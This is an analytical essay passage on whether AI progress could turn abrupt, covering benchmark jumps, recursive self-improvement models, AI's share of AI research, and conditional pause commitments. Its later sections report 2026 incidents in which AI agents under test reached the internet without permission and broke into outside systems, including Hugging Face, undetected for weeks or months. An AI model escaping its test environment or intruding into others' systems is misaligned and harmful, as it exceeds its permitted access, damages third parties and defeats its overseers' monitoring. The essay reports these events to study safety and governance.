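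### Sudden gains on single tests

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9 per cent, but on a different harness, with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage information over a long task. The fair comparison with the March score is therefore 62.7 per cent.

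Scores rose even more on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but the problems changed during that time. The best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. On the new version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 about 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which would be 42 of the 43 problems.

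The corrections can explain only a little of this. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could have earned credit for any of them, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would have been about 9 per cent on the sound problems, still far below 98 per cent.

The largest departure from a forecast concerns how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon under this restriction is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier made a forecast using data up to April 2026. Their median prediction was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If Astra's horizon is 30 minutes, it came more than three years early. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks,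 but even the bottom of the full range, which runs from 8 minutes to an hour, is ahead of the forecast.

### How a smooth average can contain sudden gains

If AI went from 0 to 100 per cent on one of ten tests each year, starting with the easiest, every test would show a sudden jump, but the average would rise by ten points every year. Real benchmarks overlap more than this, and Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but the same principle applies. A test shows little progress while it is far too hard for models. Scores rise quickly when models reach its level, and the test stops being informative once they solve nearly everything.

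GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. Epoch scored it at 167, 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5, released nearly three months earlier. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that gain would take about four months, so GPT-6 Astra was about one month ahead of the trend on the broad index. It was more than three years ahead of a forecast for a narrower ability.

Sudden gains on single tests are also easier to find than steady ones. Researchers design new benchmarks to be too hard for current models, so scores start near zero and can only rise. Developers then concentrate on skills they can train efficiently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers.

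Genewein and colleagues attribute the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small improvements that add up. They think breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed less.

Even the size of a jump depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of additional heat. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, between the March figure and September's 62.7 per cent. The two increases were nearly equal in percentage points, at 30 and 33. In odds (the share of the test a model passed divided by the share it failed), the first increase was about 86-fold and the second only fourfold. Neither scale is obviously the right one. The straight line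 on Epoch's index therefore shows that progress on that scale was predictable, which is useful for forecasting, but it can't show that AI became more capable by an equal amount each year.

So far, the record favours Christiano over anyone who expected a sudden leap to general ability, since the largest break in the Epoch index amounted to only about ten months of progress. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose view allows for smooth scores before a threshold. The record also shows that specific abilities can arrive years before forecasters expect them, and a smooth average offers little protection if one of those abilities is dangerous.

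### Why the trend may not hold when AI takes over research

The tests on which AI has improved most leave out much of what researchers do. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

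Performance inside companies also lags behind the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines OpenAI's data on its own research. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Naam concludes that the forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tests that are too tidy.

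His evidence suggests that full automation of research is further away than the benchmarks imply, but it doesn't show that the remaining progress will be gradual. If poor judgement is holding back models that are already excellent at programming and mathematics, better judgement could suddenly make those skills much more useful. This would be the missing piece that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But judgement might equally improve a little with each model, as most abilities have.

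A smooth increase in automation could also produce a sudden increase in the speed of research. Suppose that AI does its share of the work a hundred times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. When AI's share rises from 80 to 90 per cent, research goes from about 5 times its original speed to about 9 times. When the share rises from 90 to 100 per cent, the speed jumps to 100 times the original, because research no longer has to wait for people. The real effect would be smaller if experiments still needed weeks on scarce chips.

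Genewein and colleagues write that such a feedback loop could in principle make growth faster than exponential, though limits normally slow such growth. They say nobody yet knows where those limits lie for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. People directed the work behind every model on Epoch's line, so extending the line cannot show what happens once they no longer do.

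## Could AI that does AI research make the transition abrupt?

AI has improved at a fairly steady pace while people directed the research, but that pace might change if AI took over the research. The mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which quotes Good, credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with coining it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated Good's claim as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself.

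Good was too confident that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Better machines speed up research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each new one may take more work. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an explosion happens only if self-improvement outweighs these diminishing returns. So even an AI that could do everything human researchers do might not set one off. Cunningham and colleagues look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without the developer adding staff or chips.

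### A model of self-improving software

Economists have a standard model of how research improves a technology. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured so that when *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute for the same ability. Let *R* be the amount of research. The speed at which *A* rises is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much additional research helps. If λ is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β. If *R* stays the same and β is positive, growth slows as the software improves.

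If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then becomes a constant times *A*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes six months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next takes about 13 per cent less time. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

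| Improvement in software | Months if λ = 0.8 | Months if λ = 1 | Months if λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 121 | 60 | 35 |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 605 | 120 | 43 |

When λ is 1.2, the first doubling takes 6 months, the second 5.2, the third 4.5, and so on. The total time never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.871), or about 46 months, no matter how many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means the software becomes infinitely good before the end of the fourth year.

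No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula no longer describes anything real at that point. After 38 doublings, the next would take less than a day. A training run that needs 10²⁵ operations today would then need about 4 × 10¹³, which a single H100 chip at full speed could perform in about 0.04 seconds. Something the formula leaves out, such as the time an experiment takes, would slow progress long before then. The 46-month figure is therefore not a forecast, but the model is still useful for working out whether progress speeds up or slows down while its assumptions hold.

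Even in the accelerating case, growth starts slowly. The growth rate takes 23 months to double, and anyone who timed the first few doublings would notice that they were getting shorter. At the end, the software goes from a thousandfold improvement to a millionfold one in less than nine months. That would be very fast, but it would follow a curve that people could have projected.

The transition could be more abrupt if the amount of research suddenly jumped. Suppose that λ is only 0.8, but AI suddenly becomes good enough to replace researchers and a developer gets a hundred times as much research as before. Progress would at first be 100^0.8 times as fast, or about 40 times. The first doubling would take less than five days instead of six months, and the software would improve a thousandfold in about three months. Each doubling would still take longer than the last, so the process would not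 sustain itself, but the software would improve enormously before progress became slow again.

### The returns to research

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past progress. If the growth rate *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β has been steady, *R*^λ and *A*^β must have grown at the same rate, so λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. A ratio above 1 means acceleration in the simple model.

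Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate, by researchers mostly at Epoch AI, that algorithmic progress triples *A* each year. They assume that research, which includes both staff and the chips used for experiments, has also tripled each year, so the ratio is 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. One is 3.5-fold a year when every stage of training is included, and another, which Epoch published in 2026, is tenfold. Tenfold progress would raise the ratio to about 2.1.

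Cunningham and colleagues note that a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, and an earlier study by Epoch researchers both found that software progress does not keep accelerating on its own when the amount of research stays the same. Any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research.

The simple model assumes that this addition rises in proportion to *A*. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much better software increases ability, and how much that extra ability increases research. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging from past models, doubling either training compute or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the ratio λ/β is 1, they calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point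 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

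That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, and a lower one would raise the threshold. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and 9 per cent would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing much faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster as a result, each unit of it has produced less progress than they assume, which would raise the threshold.

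### Experiments need compute

An AI that does AI research still needs chips to test its ideas. According to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A developer can start another copy of an AI researcher in moments, whereas the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

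How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experimenting. Better researchers might design smaller experiments or choose ideas more carefully, or they might only wait longer for the same chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose labour and experimental compute count equally in research, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the compute stays the same. The last column is based on the earlier example, in which λ is 0.8 and doubling the software would otherwise take six months.

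| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Time for the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50-fold | 8 days |
| 1 | 10-fold | 4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 3.5 months |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None | 6 months |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the research effort, so the sudden leap in the earlier example would almost disappear.

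Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at AI companies. Their estimates implied that labour and compute can replace each other in one version of their model, but not in the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more compute to others, then compare the results, but they admit that this would be expensive.

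Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress made pre-training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements therefore help only in very large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough training compute to use them, so AI researchers could have to wait for more chips before their new methods were useful.

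Another limit is that AI helps with some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. Progress might then come in "growth spurts", which end when the easy gains run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging fruit. More robots would pick the low fruit sooner, but someone would still need a ladder to pick the rest.

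More compute could remove some of these limits, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. It depends on customers, construction and power supplies. In America, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Other obstacles to self-improvement

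Genewein and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind report, examine several more obstacles and possible ways around them. They are least worried about research becoming harder. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s, and training people takes years. A company could start running 18 times as many AI researchers within hours if it moved its existing chips to the task. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, that growth alone would allow the same increase after about 15 months. But the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, which this comparison leaves out.

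Genewein and colleagues also say that AI can self-improve without redesigning itself. It can generate training data for the next model, as AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Groups of AIs might also become more capable by dividing their work and reinvesting the resources they save. These routes make it less likely that a shortage of good code or human writing alone would stop self-improvement.

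A harder obstacle is evaluation, because an AI that changes itself has to know whether the change was an improvement. AlphaZero could tell by whether it won its games. A computer can also check a proof or time a program, but nobody has a quick and reliable test of general intelligence above the human level. Without one, self-improvement might stall, or the AI might get better at its tests and worse at everything else. Genewein and colleagues call this one of the most plausible practical barriers. AI has recently advanced fastest where computers can check the answers, which supports their view.

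Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from concepts people have already worked out. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, however much of that writing it read. If superintelligence requires new concepts, and an AI has to test them against the physical world, its progress could be limited to the pace of laboratory science. The argument is speculative, and it applies more to physics and biology than to software, where experiments are computations. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if no single AI could pass the barrier, large groups of AIs might still become superintelligent by working together at great speed.

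Genewein and colleagues do not predict which obstacles will matter. They think self-improvement may soon stall, or the resources it needs may grow too fast to sustain. They also think it plausible that AGI would speed up research until it reached some other limit, even if each AI researcher were no better than a human one.

### How much of the research AI does now

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per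 cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its July records into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

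The 26 per cent figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The figure's rapid rise since February is more striking than its level, but it comes from a new index that nobody outside the company has reproduced.

People now delay much of the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic study, in which AI agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees by August. But the agents spent about 80 per cent of each session waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, because the agents produce code faster than people can check it.

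This slows progress for now but could allow a jump later. An agent that waits 80 per cent of the time could do five times as much work if it never had to wait. A company that came to trust its agents to work alone could suddenly increase its supply of AI labour without a better model or more chips. Shortages of compute for experiments would then limit how much progress that labour produced.

The amount of code engineers produce can be a misleading measure of their productivity. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that engineers at Anthropic submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, but the study cautions that more code is not necessarily better code. Thomas Kwa of METR examined an earlier figure from Anthropic, an eightfold rise in the code each contributor adds per day. He argued that, under standard economic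 assumptions, this rise means coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain than the increase in code.

OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company's September report in which the daily cost of the median researcher's AI use rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The cost doesn't measure how much AI helped the researchers. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express.

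Choosing what to investigate may be the last part of research that AI takes over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing the code and overseeing training, from research itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the staff 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. METR's November tests of judgement and Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research tasks gave less favourable results.

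### Has research already accelerated?

For much of 2026, well-informed observers expected AI to have little effect on the overall pace of progress. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi.

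METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast suggests that they were too cautious. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

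Software progress may have accelerated even more. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have multiplied effective compute by another three each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If Anthropic's earlier progress had the same mix, and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have had to improve about three times as fast as before for overall progress to accelerate 1.9 times. This inference is rough because the index may not track effective compute so closely.

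METR's figure is also uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

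Staff at Anthropic gave a far higher figure in informal polls. They estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's surveys in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report recommended larger samples, different wording and finer-grained answer options.

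Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. It put the acceleration at at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports, and at 1.7 times in its later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now passed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

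A twofold acceleration falls short of an explosion, and it may reflect a single large boost from AI, after which progress will continue at the new pace. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising even if staff and compute stayed the same. METR's figure cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities, because it compares one year with an earlier period and Anthropic has hired many people and bought many chips over the past year. The figure still makes complacency harder to justify. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert put the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) put it at 8 per cent. If Anthropic's index is a fair guide, one leading company got almost halfway to that threefold increase within about a year.

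The acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely in the near term to speed up in tasks such as programming and mathematics than in everything people do. AI could then become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a business or a biology laboratory. But they also point out that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples, which could quickly make progress broad. That would be a discontinuity in general ability, and no one could predict its date from the trend in programming scores.

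What happens next depends mainly on bottlenecks. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic's redactions also cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

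## Would there be enough warning to stop in time?

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed suggests that people may have less time to react to a dangerous ability than they once expected. Supporters of a ban on precursors conclude that the ban must come before the danger appears. Their conclusion requires both that the transition be abrupt and that warnings be absent, come too late, or fail to persuade anyone to stop.

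### Stopping before the danger is visible

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's governance team, makes the most detailed case for acting early. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop a dangerous ability, so governments should set limits low enough to leave a wide safety margin. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared current AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

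Their other main reason is that a ban on large training runs leaves existing models in use, which is acceptable as long as none of them is dangerous. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, anyone who has its parameters can run it. Governments would then have to control its use as well, and to do that they would have to monitor much more closely what people do with their chips. An AI that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it might find algorithms that made up for limits on hardware.

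In August 2025, Scher said that nobody had trained a dangerous model, as far as he knew. That became harder to say in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra models might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI began to monitor Astra's training and testing, as well as every use of Astra that involves tools. It estimates that monitored work takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. A government would find it much harder to impose such monitoring on everyone with a copy of a model than a company would on its own machines.

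The comparison with a cliff is weak because it doesn't tell us when to stop. Nobody knew in 2019 which model would be the first dangerous one either, and a halt then would have prevented everything AI has done since. Anyone who wants to stop now needs a reason to think that the edge is near or that stopping will become harder. Scher and colleagues argue both, citing experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and warning that AI chips are spreading and that states may build secret facilities.

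### How far progress would overshoot

Suppose a measure of ability doubles every *d* months, and a halt takes effect *L* months after people decide on it. That measure then grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before progress stops.

| Delay before the halt works | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
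| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

METR's time horizon for the best models is about a working week and doubles roughly every four months. If a halt took effect only after a year, the horizon would by then have reached about eight working weeks, or 64 if it doubled every two months.

A model with eight times the time horizon isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Its risks might barely change over three doublings, or a single doubling might give it an ability that nobody can defend against. The size of the overshoot also depends on which index is used. The same twelve-month delay that multiplies the time horizon by eight would raise the record on Epoch's index by only 8 per cent, from GPT-6 Astra's 167 to about 181, because that index rises by about 14 points a year.

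To allow for an eightfold overshoot, governments would have to act when AI's ability was only an eighth of the dangerous level. But they don't know what that level is. If two experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, and ability doubles every four months, their deadlines for acting will be 13 months apart, so uncertainty about the threshold can matter as much as a year's delay in stopping.

The table is also based on a constant rate of progress. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, ability would grow slightly more than sixteenfold in a year. A single invention could be a bigger surprise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. They point out that people would have plenty of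 time to see an agreement weakening if progress were steady, but might have very little if there were another invention like this.

Yudkowsky and Soares use bacteria to show why even smooth growth can surprise people. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe a colony that doubles every hour, taking a day or two to become visible and then covering the dish within hours. They quote a saying that people can only react to exponential change too early or too late. But people can also prepare to react faster. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the response delay from twelve months to three reduces the overshoot from eightfold to 1.7-fold. This favours building the capacity to halt AI now, even if governments don't use it yet. The treaty's drafters rejected this milder course.

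### Would people agree that the time had come?

A measurement helps only if people accept what it means. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that they wouldn't. He described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

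Yudkowsky expected the signs of approaching AGI to always be open to argument, as smoke is an ambiguous sign of fire. Even the people who make a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

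*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which can frighten people without showing them how close AGI is. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow, but there was no such agreement about this or any other test.

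Yudkowsky was right about the disagreement but too pessimistic about people's fear of looking foolish. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the United Nations Security Council that people could lose control of advanced AI, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Discussing the danger had become respectable by then, but people still disagreed about the signs. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the American homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence had caused a series of computer failures in November. Investigators instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

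In his essay, Yudkowsky argued for starting research on AI safety without waiting for a sign that AGI is near. Such research costs fairly little if AGI turns out to be far away. A ban could cost far more, so someone can accept his argument for early research and still want stronger evidence before a ban.

### Promises to stop at a measured ability

Conditional commitments are the main alternative to an immediate ban. A developer or government names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and promises to stop if a model passes the test before adequate safeguards exist. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on such a rule, and it requires a halt only if the ability appears. But the test has to detect the ability early enough, and the developer has to keep the promise when rivals are close behind.

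Two leading companies made promises of this kind in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change responds to a real problem, since a careful developer that stops alone may be overtaken by a careless one. But the company no longer promises to pause in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to take risks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese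 company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want an agreement that binds every country.

OpenAI's threshold had more effect. In August 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its work: evidence that Astra might be "critical", and a break-in that its models had already carried out. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have slowed down because of the threshold alone.

### The warnings of summer 2026

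In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment by Anthropic.

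| Incident | When it happened | When the company recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents first reach the internet | 26 May | 19–20 July | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first reported | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| A fourth incident at Anthropic | January | August | About 7 months |

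Some of OpenAI's staff noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

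The January incident is the most troubling for conditional commitments, because a promise to stop at a dangerous ability does nothing if the developer's tests miss that ability. When Anthropic weakened its promise in February, one of its models had already broken into outside systems, and the company did not find out for another six months. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release "did not warn us" of such severe misbehaviour.

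Once the companies understood what had happened, they acted quickly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and postponed its largest training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments, most of which were running again by the end of August.

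In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Earlier in the year, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

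So most of the delay came before the companies recognised the problem, and better monitoring could shorten that period. If ability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.4-fold in eight weeks and 3.4-fold in seven months, both well below the eightfold overshoot in the earlier example. But these companies were pausing their own work, and a halt that bound every company and country would take much longer to arrange.

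The pauses were also brief. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, so even if they had stopped all progress at the company, they would have delayed its next models by less than a month. The pauses did disrupt research and give engineers time to repair real faults, so they seem to be more than the "performative restraint" that War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns the industry's calls to slow down could become. They show that companies will stop to fix their security, but whether companies would stop because a model had become too capable is untested.

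### Were these the warnings that gradualists expected?

In the gradual takeoff that Christiano describes, weaker AIs misbehave while people can still study them and win governments' support. The incidents of 2026 fit this description fairly well, since they did limited damage and led to investigations, pauses and better monitoring. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used similar words, as Rai reports. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "significant loss of control events" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and said similar ones could easily happen in financial markets.

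People who agreed that this was a warning drew different lessons from it. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards and might sometimes have to slow down. Soares called the incident "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue", arguing that it misleadingly compares AI agents to people and hides other important issues.

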